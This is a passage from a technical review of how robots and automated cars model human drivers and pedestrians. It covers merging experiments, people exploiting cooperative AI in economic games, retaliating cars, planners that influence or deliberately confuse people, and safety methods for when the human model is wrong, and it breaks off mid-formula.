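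In the first experiment, the simulated driver matched the theory exactly. The theory-of-mind robot merged in front of the driver before it had any data on how the driver responded to other cars. Its model already assumed that the driver disliked being close to other vehicles, which implied that the driver would slow down. The black-box network's training data contained no such reactions, so it predicted that the robot's plan would have almost no effect on the driver, and the robot using it let the driver pass.

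More data didn't necessarily fix this. Recordings of a robot driving at constant speed near the human improved the theory-of-mind model, but the black-box network couldn't extrapolate from those mild reactions to the stronger one needed for the merge. Letting the black-box robot collect its own data also failed. It predicted that the driver wouldn't react, so it never tried to merge in front and never recorded the driver making room. It matched the theory-of-mind model only when the researchers supplied examples from a robot that already drove optimally, and it needed roughly ten times as much data. The model-free robot used several orders of magnitude more data and still did worse.

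This first test was the best case for theory of mind, because the theory was correct and the features were suitable. Swamy and colleagues acknowledge that the theory-of-mind robot could have got as stuck as the black box from a different starting point. The model-free robot also had to learn how its own car moves, while the others had that information from the start.

#### Drivers who don't fit the theory

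The researchers next changed the simulated driver in eight ways. One version had blind spots, one planned only a single step ahead, one stopped in a panic when a car came too close behind, and one tried to stay in front of the robot. Others had different acceleration limits or distance preferences. The theory-of-mind robot did better at first with every version. After enough data of the right kind, the black-box robot matched it in most cases but never outperformed it.

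The theory-of-mind model also transferred better. When the researchers trained both models on the original driver and tested them on the altered ones, the black-box model's predictions got worse because the drivers' movements no longer looked like the training data. Some altered drivers were slower, which made merging easier, and the theory-of-mind robot earned more reward with them than with the original driver.

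That robot won because two errors canceled out, not because it predicted better. It wrongly predicted that the driver who wanted to stay in front would slow down a lot. It also planned only a few steps ahead, and over that period an accurate forecast made merging look worse than waiting, even though merging earned more reward over the whole drive. A "good plan" here means one that earned the car more reward. This one was an aggressive merge in front of a driver who didn't want to let it in.

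Swamy and colleagues warn that the errors could just as easily add up in another environment. They expect black-box models to perform best in most settings once they have enough data. No people took part, so the study shows how the methods can fail but not how often they would fail with real drivers.

### Better predictions and worse plans

Near a decision threshold, the direction of a model's error matters more than its size, so a less accurate model can produce the better decision even if its errors don't cancel. In the merge example, the car should merge if the driver yields more than about 91% of the time. Suppose the true figure is 92%, so merging is worth +1.2. A model that predicts 90% is off by 2 points and makes the car wait, while one that predicts 99% is off by 7 points but correctly makes it merge.

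*Closing the Loop* (Bouzidi, Schlauch and colleagues, 2025) tested predictors with working planners and also found that higher accuracy on recordings didn't always make an automated car drive better. In some cases, versions with up to 86% fewer parameters did as well or better. Driving also depended on whether the forecasts stayed consistent from one moment to the next, since a planner has to act on each of them. Similarly, the neural network in the lab test by Poddar and colleagues stayed accurate among real people but didn't improve the robot's navigation.

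Accuracy on recordings still has some use. *Scaling Laws of Motion Forecasting and Planning* (2025) reports that as models of one design get larger, both their predictions and their driving improve. The mismatch between the two may therefore arise mostly when researchers compare different designs, which can make different kinds of mistakes.

#### Imitating people instead of outguessing them

A machine can also use a human model to copy people. Ficici and Pfeffer (2008), in *Modeling how Humans Reason about Others with Partial Information*, tested this in a negotiation game where players needed colored chips to move toward a goal. Two proposers each offered a trade to a responder, who could accept one offer or neither. The proposers couldn't see each other's chips.

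The researchers fitted three models of human proposers to games among 69 people. In the simplest, proposers considered only their own options. In the second they also reasoned about the responder, and in the third about both the responder and the rival proposer. The researchers then built two computer players from each model. One made the offer a human would most likely make. The other used the model to predict the rival and chose the offer with the highest expected gain for itself. The computer players played against new people from 45 starting positions.

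| Model of human proposers | Points from imitating people | Points from best-responding |
|---|---|---|
| Considers only its own options | 574 | 1,427 |
| Also reasons about the responder | 1,325 | 1,575 |
| Reasons about the responder and the rival | 1,739 | 1,531 |

People in the same position earned 1,693. The top imitator beat the top best-responder by about 10%, but imitation did better than best-responding only with the most accurate of the three models.

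The best-responders lost points because their model of the responder overestimated how often people would accept greedy offers. The strongest one gained about 103 points per accepted offer, compared with 67 for the best imitator, but people accepted only 15 of its offers, compared with 26 of the imitator's. A planner that searches for the most profitable action tends to find actions whose value the model overestimates. The best imitator used the same model of the responder but had also learned people's preference for more generous offers, so it avoided that mistake.

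### Who moves first on real roads

Predictions also depend on the order of moves a model assumes. A Stackelberg model has one driver respond to another, while the Nash models described earlier have them choose at the same time. In *Choose Your Game Wisely*, Li, Nie and colleagues (2026) looked for both patterns in 11,879 vehicle interactions from six datasets, covering highways, city streets, intersections and roundabouts.

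For each vehicle, they estimated the speed it would have kept given the road ahead, and noted when its actual speed differed from this by more than 0.3 meters per second for at least 0.4 seconds. They counted an interaction as simultaneous if both vehicles' changes fell within 0.4 seconds of each other. Depending on the dataset and type of interaction, 34% to 59% were simultaneous and 34% to 55% sequential. In most of the rest, only one vehicle changed speed. For merges alone, 44% to 59% were simultaneous and 34% to 48% sequential. A planner that always assumes the same order will therefore often be wrong.

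The order was stable in 80% to 100% of the sequential interactions, which Li and colleagues take as support for leader–follower models. But they count an interaction as stable unless the order reverses at least twice, which is a lenient definition given that most interactions lasted only a few seconds.

When one driver changes speed after another, the second may not be responding to the first. Both may be reacting to a traffic light or a third vehicle that the second driver noticed later, or the second driver may have decided to slow down before the first did anything. A driver can also respond by holding speed when they would otherwise have slowed down, which a measure based on changes in speed could miss.

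Li and colleagues therefore checked separately whether one vehicle made a new change in speed within two seconds of the other's first change. They report that it did in about 41% of the pairs they could assess. This figure is hard to interpret because it excludes pairs with no response, and in the remaining 59% the vehicle had already changed speed before the other one did. If they counted each interaction in both directions, the figure would be near 50% even if the driver who changed speed second was always responding to the first.

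About 64% of the detected responses came within 0.4 seconds, less than the half-second reaction time Broaddus and colleagues assume. Many of these drivers were probably anticipating the other vehicle or reacting to something earlier. The study is good evidence about timing, but as Li and colleagues acknowledge, it can't show which game drivers are playing.

### When modeling the response pays

Modeling the response is most likely to help when a person and a machine are about to need the same space and who will go first is undecided. The advantage in Washington came almost entirely from drivers who had someone to react to. When people are far apart, or when no plausible response would change the machine's decision, a constant-velocity forecast takes less computation and is probably about as good.

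The choice between a theory-of-mind model and a black-box model depends mostly on the data. A theory-of-mind model's assumptions about people's goals help when there are few examples of people responding to the action the machine is evaluating. A black-box model needs those examples, and ordinary recordings contain few of them.

Repeating Swamy and colleagues' comparison with real people in a driving simulator would settle this question. The same planner, with the same reward function, would drive using a fixed forecast, a black-box conditional predictor and a theory-of-mind model in turn. To collect training data, the researchers would have the car start merges at random moments and at gaps of many sizes, including ones where nobody had made room. This would separate drivers' responses to a merge from the circumstances in which cars normally merge. The researchers would then test each model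 on new drivers, measuring prediction errors, travel time, near misses and how much the car delayed the driver.

Modeling how people respond is worth the extra effort only if it outperforms the fixed forecast in tight gaps. If the black box did as well after training on enough random merges, the main advantage of theory of mind would be that it needs less data. Repeating the test with a planner that looks further ahead would show whether theory of mind still does better without the benefit of a short planning horizon.

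## Whether people exploit machines and learn to resist their influence

A model of human behavior can be accurate when engineers fit it and wrong a month later, because people learn to predict the machine too. In the merge example, a driver who holds speed in front of a merging car risks a crash, which carries a penalty of 50. If the driver has learned that the car is cautious and always backs off, holding speed carries no penalty and yielding still carries a penalty of 1, so the driver should never yield. People can also learn to get around an assertive car.

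### A car that always backs off

In *Stackelberg Punishment and Bully-Proofing Autonomous Vehicles*, Cooper, Lee and colleagues (2019) used an online game to test how people treat a cautious car. Each person drove across a one-lane bridge while an automated car approached from the other side. The car that started closer to the bridge had the right of way, and each person started closer in half of the 20 rounds. People earned 13 cents a round, minus 1 cent for every two seconds they took to cross.

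For the 18 people in the control group, the automated car obeyed the right-of-way rules but reversed off the bridge if the person drove onto it out of turn. The researchers called it bullying when someone forced the car back and finished first, or blocked it until the round ended. For the 37 people in the experimental group, the car behaved the same way until the person bullied it. In the next round, it drove onto the bridge and crossed slowly, making the person wait. If the person then obeyed the rules, the car returned to its original behavior.

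| | Car that always backs off | Car that retaliates |
|---|---|---|
| People who bullied it at least once | 16 of 18 | 31 of 37 |
| Of those, people who did it again | 16 of 16 | 17 of 31 |
| Called their own driving fair | 32% | 73% |
| Called the car's driving fair | 91% | 85% |

Retaliation cut repeat bullying from 100% to 55% (p = 0.0016). Most of the people who bullied the retaliating car again stopped after a few more rounds. The fairness ratings suggest that people in the control group knew they were being unfair, since only a third defended their own driving. One wrote that the other car was "completely submissive." People rated the retaliating car almost as fair as the cautious one, and the difference was not statistically significant.

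The retaliating car also honked while someone was bullying it and throughout the punishment round. Cooper and colleagues noticed that without the horn, people didn't understand why the car was driving so slowly. They didn't test the horn separately, so some of the effect may come from the honking. However, people's comments afterward were mostly about the money they had lost.

#### Punishment with a cap

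In a repeated game, a player can make cooperation worthwhile for the other side by threatening to punish selfish behavior later. Game theorists call this result the folk theorem. The harshest punishment on the bridge would be to block it forever, but then the car would never cross either. Cooper and colleagues instead looked for the policy that earns the car the most while keeping the driver's earnings at or below a cap $\theta$:

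$$\max_{\pi_R} V_R\big(\pi_R, \pi_H^*(\pi_R)\big) \quad \text{subject to} \quad V_H\big(\pi_R, \pi_H^*(\pi_R)\big) \le \theta$$

Here $\pi_R$ is the car's policy, $\pi_H^*(\pi_R)$ is the driver's best response to it, and $V_R$ and $V_H$ are the two sides' expected earnings. Without the cap, this is an ordinary Stackelberg game, and the car's best policy is to exploit its lead by crossing first every time, even when the driver has the right of way. With a cap of 2 cents, the car blocks the driver for 18 seconds and then moves on.

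Judging from the points at which the computed policy changes, a driver earns about 12 cents if the car yields and 10 cents if the car goes first. Bullying therefore gains the driver about 2 cents, and the punishment costs 8 to 10 cents in the next round. Everyone in the experiment was certain to meet the car again, but a driver on a real road may never see the same car twice. An 8-cent punishment outweighs the 2-cent gain only if the driver has more than a 25% chance of facing it. A company could raise that chance by having its cars share records of who had bullied them, but it would then be keeping files on other drivers. A car that blocks a real bridge also delays everyone waiting behind the person it is punishing.

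The calculation is also hard to scale up. The researchers reduced the game to four positions for each car and ten moves for each side, but the tree still had 2.6 million situations.

### Exploiting cooperative AI in other games

People also take advantage of machines in settings other than driving. In *Algorithm exploitation*, Karpus, Krüger and colleagues (2021) ran nine experiments in which people played for money against an anonymous human or an AI. The AI cooperated as often as human players had in the same position.

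The clearest result came from the Trust game. The first player can end the game with 30 points for each side or hand the decision to the second player, who chooses between 70 points each and taking 100 while the first player gets nothing. Of the second players whose partner had trusted them, 75% shared the points with a human but only 34% with an AI. Yet 83% had predicted that the AI would cooperate, compared with 79% for a human partner.

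The Chicken game is more like the merge. Each player gets 70 points if both cooperate and nothing if both push ahead. If only one pushes ahead, that player gets 100 and the other gets 20. The cooperation rate was 69% with a human and 56% with an AI.

People seem to have exploited the AI for their own gain rather than for the pleasure of beating a machine. Karpus and colleagues tested this with the Stag Hunt, in which a player who defects against a cooperative partner beats the partner but earns 50 points instead of 100. People cooperated about as often with an AI as with a human. They also felt less guilty about exploiting an AI. In another game, the partner had already taken a risk for the person's benefit, and the person could split \$2 evenly or keep it all. Among people with a human partner, 43% split the money, compared with 22% of those with an AI. Those who kept it all felt significantly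 less guilty if the partner was an AI.

These results may not hold everywhere. In *Human cooperation with artificial agents varies across countries*, Karpus, Shirai and colleagues (2025) repeated two of the games with 600 people in Japan and compared them with the earlier players, who were in the United States.

| Share who cooperated | US, human partner | US, AI partner | Japan, human partner | Japan, AI partner |
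|---|---|---|---|---|
| Trust game, second player | 75% | 34% | 66% | 56% |
| Prisoner's Dilemma | 49% | 36% | 41% | 42% |
| Chicken | 69% | 56% | Not tested | Not tested |
| Stag Hunt | 86% | 80% | Not tested | Not tested |

The researchers had predicted that people in Japan would exploit the AI too. They describe the effect as absent there, but the data don't establish that. The 10-point gap in the Trust game could be chance or a weaker form of the American effect. The evidence that the two countries differ is stronger. On a scale from 0 to 6, people in Japan who had exploited an AI rated their guilt at 2.5 on average, compared with 0.7 in the United States. A model of human behavior fitted to drivers in one country may therefore misjudge how often people elsewhere will take advantage of a self-driving car.

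Other experiments had similar results to the American ones. *The art of compensation* cites a review of more than 90 experiments with computer players, which found that people behave more selfishly toward them and try to exploit them. It also describes a study in which groups of six had to contribute enough money to avoid a shared loss. Replacing three people with AI players that had been good at avoiding the loss didn't make the groups more successful, but it raised the remaining people's average earnings. Those people may have contributed less while the AI players made up the difference. *Adverse reactions to the use of large language models in social interactions* (2025) reports that people made choices that lowered payoffs in all five of its games when their partner was an AI. One was a coordination game, where players usually gain little by letting the other side down, so selfishness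 may not be the only cause.

Exploiting an AI is easier in these games than in traffic, because nobody can get hurt and the players never meet again. In the Trust game, the second player also knows that the AI has already cooperated, whereas a driver who pushes ahead has to guess whether the car will brake. People also have to guess in Chicken, but the result for that game is less certain. When Karpus and colleagues repeated it with different descriptions of the AI, more people cooperated with the AI. They attribute this partly to people exploiting the AI less and partly to people being more cautious and cooperative in general during the COVID-19 pandemic.

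### People who know that a machine is learning

A person can also act now to change what a machine will do later. Treiman, Ho and Kool (2024) studied this in *The consequences of AI training on human decision-making* using the ultimatum game, in which one player proposes how to split some money and the other accepts or rejects the offer. If the second player rejects it, neither gets anything. Each of the five experiments had roughly 200 to 300 participants, and the payouts were between \$1 and \$6, according to the Washington University in St. Louis article *Humans change their own behavior when training AI*.

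Some participants learned that their decisions would train an AI. In the first experiment, they expected to play against that AI in a later session, and they rejected more unfair offers than the control group did, giving up money to get better offers later. But WashU reports that people training an AI also rejected more unfair offers when they had nothing to gain, so some apparently wanted the AI to be fair to others.

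Engineers who fit a model of human behavior to recordings usually assume that people would have behaved the same way if nobody were learning from them. If drivers know that a company's cars learn from traffic, some may refuse to yield to make the cars more cautious.

A car that adapts to each driver is even easier to exploit. In the earlier example, where a car edges toward the next lane to test a driver's attention, an attentive driver can look distracted by deliberately ignoring the nudge. The car's estimate of the probability that the driver is attentive falls from 50% to 10%, merging becomes worth −39.7 to the car, and it waits. The driver doesn't have to yield and gives up nothing. The robot that carried a table with a person has the same weakness, because it gives way to people who seem stubborn.

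#### When pretending costs too much

People who misrepresent their preferences to get a better offer don't always gain by it. *The Limits of Manipulation within Personalized Incentive Policies* (Araldo, Mayer and colleagues, 2026) considers a government that pays people to make greener choices and offers more to those who seem reluctant. Someone who already likes cycling might pretend to prefer driving to get a bigger subsidy. The paper cites evidence of similar behavior, in which some people worked less to qualify for a subsidy meant for the underemployed.

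Earlier models of this problem let people report a false preference. Suppose a commuter would pay £1 a day to cycle instead of driving, and the government pays reluctant cyclists £0.90 per ride. If the government believes what people say, the commuter can lie, cycle five days a week and collect £4.50. But if it learns from behavior, the commuter has to drive on most days to look reluctant. By driving four days a week, they give up enjoyment worth £4 to them and collect only one payment of £0.90.

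Araldo and colleagues calculate how long this cost protects the government. Let $C$ be the least that pretending costs in one round, and $R$ the difference between what the highest and lowest subsidies are worth to the person. Let $D$ measure how different the person's pretended choices look from their honest ones in one round. Pretending can't pay in round $t$ if

$$t < 1 + \frac{2}{D}\left(\frac{C}{R}\right)^2$$

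If $C$ is half of $R$ and $D$ is 0.05, for example, pretending can't produce a net gain in the first ten rounds. A smaller $D$ makes the protection last longer, because it takes longer to fool the government. Classifying people slowly may therefore make a system harder to exploit. In simulations based on travel in London, the losses from pretending exceeded the gains.

The result assumes that a person picks one false preference and sticks to it. Someone who drove for a month to earn the higher subsidy and then started cycling could do better, at least until the government noticed. The result also doesn't help the car in the merge, because $C$ is zero there. The driver wants to hold speed anyway, so they give up nothing by pretending to be distracted. A learning machine is most vulnerable when the behavior that earns a concession is also what the person already wants to do.

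### Influence that fades

People who meet an assertive machine repeatedly can learn to resist it. The nested planner described earlier changed how ten people drove in a simulator, and Sagheb and colleagues tested whether this kind of influence lasts. Their automated car tried to slow people down on a highway, at an intersection and at a roundabout. Each person met the car 36 times, 12 in each setting, and the car treated every encounter as a new game.

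The 45 online participants watched the start of each encounter and chose whether to yield or pass. By the last encounter, they passed the car significantly more often than at first on the highway and at the intersection, but not at the roundabout (p = 0.25). The other ten participants drove with a steering wheel and pedals, and by the end they got significantly farther than at first in all three settings.

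The two groups probably differed at the roundabout because of how the researchers measured influence. Online participants rarely yielded there even at first, perhaps because they thought they had the right of way, so the car had little influence to lose. Measuring distance can also show that someone is getting around the car more smoothly, which a yes-or-no choice can't.

The drivers had practiced alone until they scored like experts, so better steering is unlikely to explain the change. However, no comparison group drove near a car that was not designed to slow them down, so some of the improvement may come from getting used to another car. The car's goal also matters, because it earned reward only for slowing the person and avoiding a collision, and had no destination of its own. People might keep yielding longer to a car that needs to merge because its lane is ending.

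### Planning for the next encounter

Earlier models let a driver's latent strategy change in response to the car, but assumed that it always changes in the same way. Sagheb and colleagues add a second hidden quantity, the rules by which the person changes strategy, and let those rules change too:

$$u_H^t = \pi_H(x^t, z^t)$$
$$z^{t+1} = g_s(x^t, u_R^t, u_H^t, z^t, \rho^t)$$
$$\rho^{t+1} = g_l(x^t, u_R^t, u_H^t, \rho^t)$$

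The person's action depends on the situation $x$ and their current strategy $z$. The function $g_s$ describes how the strategy changes in the short term, following the rules $\rho$, and $g_l$ describes how the rules change over many encounters. For example, a driver's rule might at first be to drive more defensively after a car cuts in, but change after several merges to speeding up and closing the gap.

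The robot can't observe $z$ or $\rho$, so it keeps updating the probabilities of their possible values. It then simulates how the current encounter and later ones could unfold, and picks the action with the highest total expected reward. Older planners are simplified versions of this one. The earlier latent-strategy models hold $\rho$ constant, while the model of a driver who best-responds to the car drops $\rho$ and assumes the driver can see the car's plan.

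In one of the paper's simulations, a driver normally follows but starts to lead once the car has merged in front of them in more than three of the past six encounters. With the payoffs from the merge example, a planner that models the driver as always following merges every time, earning 10 in each of the first four encounters and crashing in the fifth, for a total of −60. If its model includes the driver's rule, the planner can merge every other time and earn 30 over six encounters without a crash.

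In 100 simulated encounters, the new planner had fewer collisions and earned more reward than the nested planner. But the researchers had programmed it with the assumption that the driver would either lead or follow, so it only had to infer which. Real drivers can change in ways that a designer hasn't included in the model.

#### Trials with 11 and 20 people

In the first trial, eleven people walked back and forth across a room to build a tower of blocks while a drone flew across their path. When a person insisted on going first, the drone had to reverse. Each person had 25 encounters with a drone that used the nested planner and 25 with one that used a simplified version of the new framework.

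The simplified planner spent significantly less time reversing. But the statistical test treats more than 300 measurements from 11 people as independent, which makes the result look more certain than it is. The nested planner reversed for longer in the last eight encounters than in the first eight, but the difference was not statistically significant (p = 0.09), so its influence didn't clearly fade.

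In the second trial, 20 people drove in a simulator, with 30 highway encounters and 30 intersection encounters for each of three planners. The first was the nested planner, the second was the same planner with random noise added to its steering and acceleration, and the third solved the full framework approximately. The third planner slowed people down more than the other two and earned more reward in both settings. It had fewer collisions than either at the intersection and about as many as the noisy planner on the highway.

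People also rated the new planner as harder to predict than the other two, including the one with random noise, and said they had to change their own driving more. Sagheb and colleagues treat these ratings as further evidence that the planner works, since people can avoid a car's influence once they can anticipate it.

### The cost of being hard to predict

The drone trial first appeared in *Towards Robots that Influence Humans over Long-Term Interaction* (Sagheb, Mun and colleagues, 2022) as a test of a robot that hides its intentions. The 2025 paper presents the same results from the same 11 people as a test of a simplified version of its framework. The trial is therefore better evidence for unpredictability than for tracking how people change.

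The drone earned a bonus for keeping people unsure of its goals:

$$R_R(x, \mathbf{u}_R, \mathbf{u}_H) + \lambda H(b)$$

Here $b$ is the person's belief about how the robot will coordinate with them, in particular whether it is trying to avoid a collision. $H$ is entropy, a measure of uncertainty, and $\lambda$ sets the size of the bonus. If there are only two possibilities, entropy is highest when the person thinks they are equally likely, so the robot gets the largest bonus when people think there is a 50% chance that it isn't trying to avoid hitting them. In the 2022 paper, Sagheb and colleagues acknowledge that such robots may "mislead" people, and note that designers normally try to make a robot's intentions clear.

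The drone did avoid people, but it switched at random between giving way early and giving way only when someone was very close, so people couldn't tell how close they had to get before it would move. Some of its success may come directly from the times it gave way late, since it then spent less time reversing.

In the merge, a small doubt about whether the car will back off is enough to make yielding the driver's better choice. If the driver thinks the car won't back off with probability $p$, the expected loss is $50p$ from holding speed and 1 from yielding, so the driver should yield if $p$ is above 2%. A bonus that pushes people toward 50% creates far more fear than is needed to make them yield. Even 2% is hard to maintain honestly, because drivers who test a car that always backs off will eventually find out, and if the car does fail to back off 2% of the time, some of those tests will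 end in a crash.

The main argument for unpredictability is that it works without an obvious loss of safety. In the 20-person trial, participants found the new planner the hardest to predict, even though it was not rewarded for confusing them, and it still had fewer collisions at the intersection. A car that adjusts to each driver will probably always be harder to predict than one that does the same thing every time. Slowing a driver down may also be good for them if they were speeding.

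But people only lose points when they crash in a simulator, so the trial is weak evidence of how they would react on a road. A driver who can't tell whether a car will give way may brake too hard or guess wrong. Cyclists and other drivers nearby face the same uncertainty, even if they have never tried to take advantage of the car. The benefits in these trials also went mainly to the machine. At the intersection, the car succeeded if it crossed first, whether or not it had the right of way.

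The bridge experiment suggests a better way to stop people from exploiting a car than making it unpredictable. The retaliating car followed a simple rule and honked to signal a violation, and many people changed their behavior because they understood what would happen next. This method only works if people can accept the rule, so it wouldn't help a car designed to always go first. If a car is designed only to take its turn, there is little reason to accept the drawbacks of unpredictability before trying a clear rule.

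Designers can also keep the more realistic human model without hiding the robot's intentions. The planner that merges every other time stays influential because it uses its influence less often, and it would work just as well if the driver knew its policy. A negative $\lambda$ would reward a robot for making its goals clearer. Repeating the 20-person trial with a negative $\lambda$ would show how much of the new planner's influence depends on people not understanding it.

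## What happens to safety when the human model is wrong

A driver who holds speed in front of a merging car may expect it to back off, or may not have seen it. *Contingencies from Observations* (Rhinehart, He and colleagues, 2021) describes two opposite errors a planner can make about such people. An underconfident planner ignores how others would respond to it, so it waits when it could safely go. An overconfident planner counts on their response and may pull out in front of someone who isn't looking. Cars that predict what other drivers will do before planning their own actions are prone to underconfidence, while cars that expect a best response from other drivers are prone to overconfidence.

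In the merge example, suppose a share $\varepsilon$ of drivers don't notice the car and hold speed, while everyone else yields. Merging without checking is then worth

$$10(1-\varepsilon) - 100\varepsilon = 10 - 110\varepsilon$$

The expected reward from merging turns negative when $\varepsilon$, the share of drivers who haven't noticed the car, is above 1/11, or about 9%. A car that assumes everyone has noticed predicts a reward of 10 and merges every time. If 20% of drivers haven't noticed, its average reward is actually −12 per merge.

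At $\varepsilon = 0.05$, merging blind has an expected value of +4.5, yet one merge in 20 ends in a crash. Nobody would allow such a car on the road, so a crash penalty of 100 is far too small. With a penalty of 10,000, merging blind has a positive expected value only if fewer than about one driver in 1,000 fails to notice, so a human model that is accurate for almost everyone can still be dangerous.

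### Why recorded drivers seem too obliging

Engineers train conditional predictors on recorded driving, using the path a human driver took in place of the car's plan. But that driver was watching the other vehicles and adjusting to them. If the path ends on the far side of an intersection, somebody probably let the driver through, so the end of the path is a clue to what happened seconds earlier. A network that learns to use this clue will predict that people yield to any plan in which the car goes first.

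Tang, Zhan and Tomizuka (2022), in *Interventional Behavior Prediction*, describe this as confusing seeing with doing. Let $x_H^t$ and $x_R^t$ be the states of the driver and the car at step $t$, and let "past" stand for everything both have done before then. From recordings, a network learns

$$P(x_H^{1:T} \mid x_R^{1:T}) \;\propto\; \prod_{t=1}^{T} P(x_H^t \mid \text{past})\; P(x_R^t \mid \text{past})$$

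The factor $P(x_R^t \mid \text{past})$ is the probability that a human in the car's place would have made that move, given what the other driver had done so far. People rarely accelerate into an intersection unless the other side is slowing down, so this factor gives extra weight to futures in which the other side slows down. An automated car that follows its plan regardless needs a different forecast:

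$$P(x_H^{1:T} \mid do(x_R^{1:T})) \;=\; \prod_{t=1}^{T} P(x_H^t \mid \text{past})$$

The extra factor is gone because the car's moves no longer depend on what the driver does.

In a simulated example, a human driver and a robot car are each 15 meters from the point where their paths cross. The human is moving at 8 meters per second and the robot at 5, so the human would normally go first, but the robot accelerates hard. In the conditional forecast, the human always yields and the cars never collide. When Tang and colleagues simulated the maneuver itself, the human sometimes didn't yield, and some runs ended in a collision. Drivers who did yield started braking much later than forecast.

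The researchers then looked for the same error in Trajectron++, one of the prediction networks that Makansi and colleagues had examined. They split each six-second plan into three equal parts and measured how much each part contributed to the forecast for the first two seconds. Nothing the car does later can affect how people move in those two seconds, so the later parts should contribute nothing. By one measure of accuracy, the later parts contributed about two-thirds as much as the first part. Blocking one of the channels that fed the plan into the network cut the later parts' contribution to about zero.

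This repair doesn't improve results on ordinary accuracy tests. Both versions had about the same position error, but the flawed one assigned a higher probability to what people actually did, so a company choosing by that probability would pick it. *Conditional Predictive Behavior Planning with Inverse Reinforcement Learning for Human-like Autonomous Driving* (Huang, Liu and colleagues, 2022) reports a more favorable result, in which conditional prediction improved both forecasts and plans. But this result has the same problem, because the main measure of a plan was how closely the plan matched what a human driver had done, which doesn't show how others would respond to a different plan.

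Another way to prevent predicted drivers from reacting to future events is to simulate traffic in small steps, as *Conditional Prediction by Simulation for Automated Driving* does (Konstantinidis, Sackmann and colleagues, 2025). Every 0.2 seconds, each simulated driver reacts only to what has already happened. Over ten seconds, 0.65% of these drivers collided, compared with 10.6% for a model trained only to copy recorded actions. The position error was still almost 14 meters by the end, and the automated car followed fixed paths, so the study doesn't show whether such forecasts lead to safer plans. Simulated drivers who almost never crash may also be too attentive to represent the drivers most likely to endanger a merging car.

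### Checking before committing

A car can often find out whether a driver has noticed it before it commits to merging. Suppose it edges toward the lane first, at a cost of 1 in lost time, and that this reveals whether the driver has noticed. The car then merges in front of drivers who have noticed and waits for the others, which is worth

$$10(1-\varepsilon) + 0 \times \varepsilon - 1 = 9 - 10\varepsilon$$

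| What the car does | Value if 5% don't notice | Value if 20% don't notice |
|---|---|---|
| Always waits | 0 | 0 |
| Merges without checking | +4.5 | −12 |
| Edges forward, then decides | +8.5 | +7 |

Edging forward is better than merging blind whenever more than 1% of drivers don't notice.

Edging forward for this reason is an example of contingency planning. An ordinary planner chooses a single sequence of moves and evaluates it against everything the driver might do. It replans as it goes, but when comparing its current options, it doesn't account for what it will learn later. A contingency planner chooses a rule for acting on what it later observes, such as "merge if the driver slows down, otherwise stop." Its calculation therefore includes the value of learning what the driver will do, without the separate bonus for reducing uncertainty that Sadigh and colleagues gave their car.

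Rhinehart and colleagues compared the approaches in the CARLA driving simulator. The car had to turn left across traffic, overtake, or turn right at a stop sign, and the other vehicle didn't always make room. Each planner attempted each maneuver 30 times.

| Planner | Reached its goal | Reached it quickly with no near-collision |
|---|---|---|
| Underconfident | 90 of 90 | 0 of 90 |
| Overconfident | 82 of 90 | 30 of 90 |
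| Contingency | 83 of 90 | 82 of 90 |

The overconfident planner chose a path for the other vehicle as well as its own, and had near-collisions when that vehicle didn't yield. The underconfident planner took too long but always arrived, whereas the contingency planner failed to arrive in seven attempts. The underconfident planner was arguably the best of the three for a passenger who isn't in a hurry.

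The other vehicles followed scripts like those used to generate the training data, so the contingency planner's human model was close to correct. A misleading reaction would be a harder test. Suppose 5% of drivers don't notice the car, and one in ten of those slows down anyway, perhaps to read a sign. The car then crashes in one encounter out of 200. Edging forward is still worth +8 if the penalty for a crash is 100, but it is worth −41.5 if the penalty is 10,000. Real cars therefore need a very reliable signal, or a way to back out after misreading one.

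### Noticing that the model has failed

A machine can also check whether its human model still fits. In the noisy-rationality model, $\beta$ measures how reliably a person picks the better action. *Probabilistically Safe Robot Planning with Confidence-Based Human Predictions* (Fisac, Bajcsy and colleagues, 2018) reinterprets $\beta$ as the robot's confidence in its model. If someone walks around a coffee spill that the robot doesn't know about, their path looks irrational under the model, so the estimate of $\beta$ falls. The robot's forecast of where the person will go then spreads out in all directions, and the robot keeps farther away.

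Suppose a person steps off the direct path 2% of the time if $\beta$ is high and 80% of the time if it is low, and the robot assigns a 99% probability to a high $\beta$. One step off the path raises the probability of a low $\beta$ from 1% to 29%, and a second step raises it to 94%. The method also gradually discounts older observations, so a long stretch of normal walking doesn't push the probability of a high $\beta$ too close to 100%.

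The researchers recorded 48 walks by 16 people and had a simulated quadcopter fly past each walker. They compared the adaptive robot with two others, one with $\beta$ fixed high and one with $\beta$ fixed low.

| Where the person walked | Result of adapting $\beta$ |
|---|---|
| Straight to a goal the robot knew about | Little difference |
| Around a spill the robot didn't know about | Kept farther away and arrived sooner |
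| To two known goals, then an unknown one | Similar distance, but several seconds faster |

People in recordings can't react to a robot, and the method assumes that they wouldn't, so these results don't cover a merge.

The main weakness of this protection is that the robot learns its model is wrong only when the person does something unexpected. As a partial remedy, Bansal and colleagues offer a method that can calculate how long a robot would take to recognize that its belief about someone is wrong, so the robot can maneuver cautiously until then.

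#### People who aren't avoiding the robot

Amiri and Hosseinzadeh (2025), in *Safe and Efficient Robot Action Planning in the Presence of Unconcerned Humans*, add a protection that works before any warning sign. Their model allows for some random behavior from everyone:

$$P(u_H) = (1-\omega)\,P_{\text{deliberate}}(u_H) + \frac{\omega}{N}$$

Here $N$ is the number of actions a person could take and $\omega$ is the weight on random behavior. In the paper's tests, $\omega$ is 0.5 and $N$ is 25, so the predicted action has a probability of 52% and every other action has 2%. Under noisy rationality, the predicted probability of a mistake gets close to zero if its consequences are bad enough, but in this model it can't fall below $\omega/N$. In the merge, with two actions and $\omega = 0.1$, the car would always assign at least a 5% chance to the driver holding speed, so it would never value a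 blind merge above +4.5.

The robot estimates separately for each person whether they are unconcerned, meaning unaware of the robot or unwilling to help avoid a collision. Suppose the model predicts that a concerned person will turn aside and an unconcerned one will keep walking. If the person keeps walking, the estimated probability that they are unconcerned rises from 50% to 96%.

In a lab trial with a small wheeled robot, the method distinguished a concerned person from an unconcerned one. The robot's path deviated from the ideal 62% more with the unconcerned person than with the concerned one. Amiri and Hosseinzadeh don't report collision rates, and the robot moved very slowly, so the trial is weak evidence about safety at higher speeds.

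### A backup that assumes the worst

A warning sign is useless if it comes too late for the car to act. A worst-case backup controller therefore checks continually whether the car could still avoid a collision if the person did the most harmful thing possible from now on. Let $g(x)$ measure how far state $x$ is from a collision, with negative values meaning that one has happened. The backup uses the value

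$$V(x) = \min\Big\{\, g(x),\; \max_{u_R}\, \min_{u_H \in\, \mathcal{U}_H} V(x') \Big\}$$

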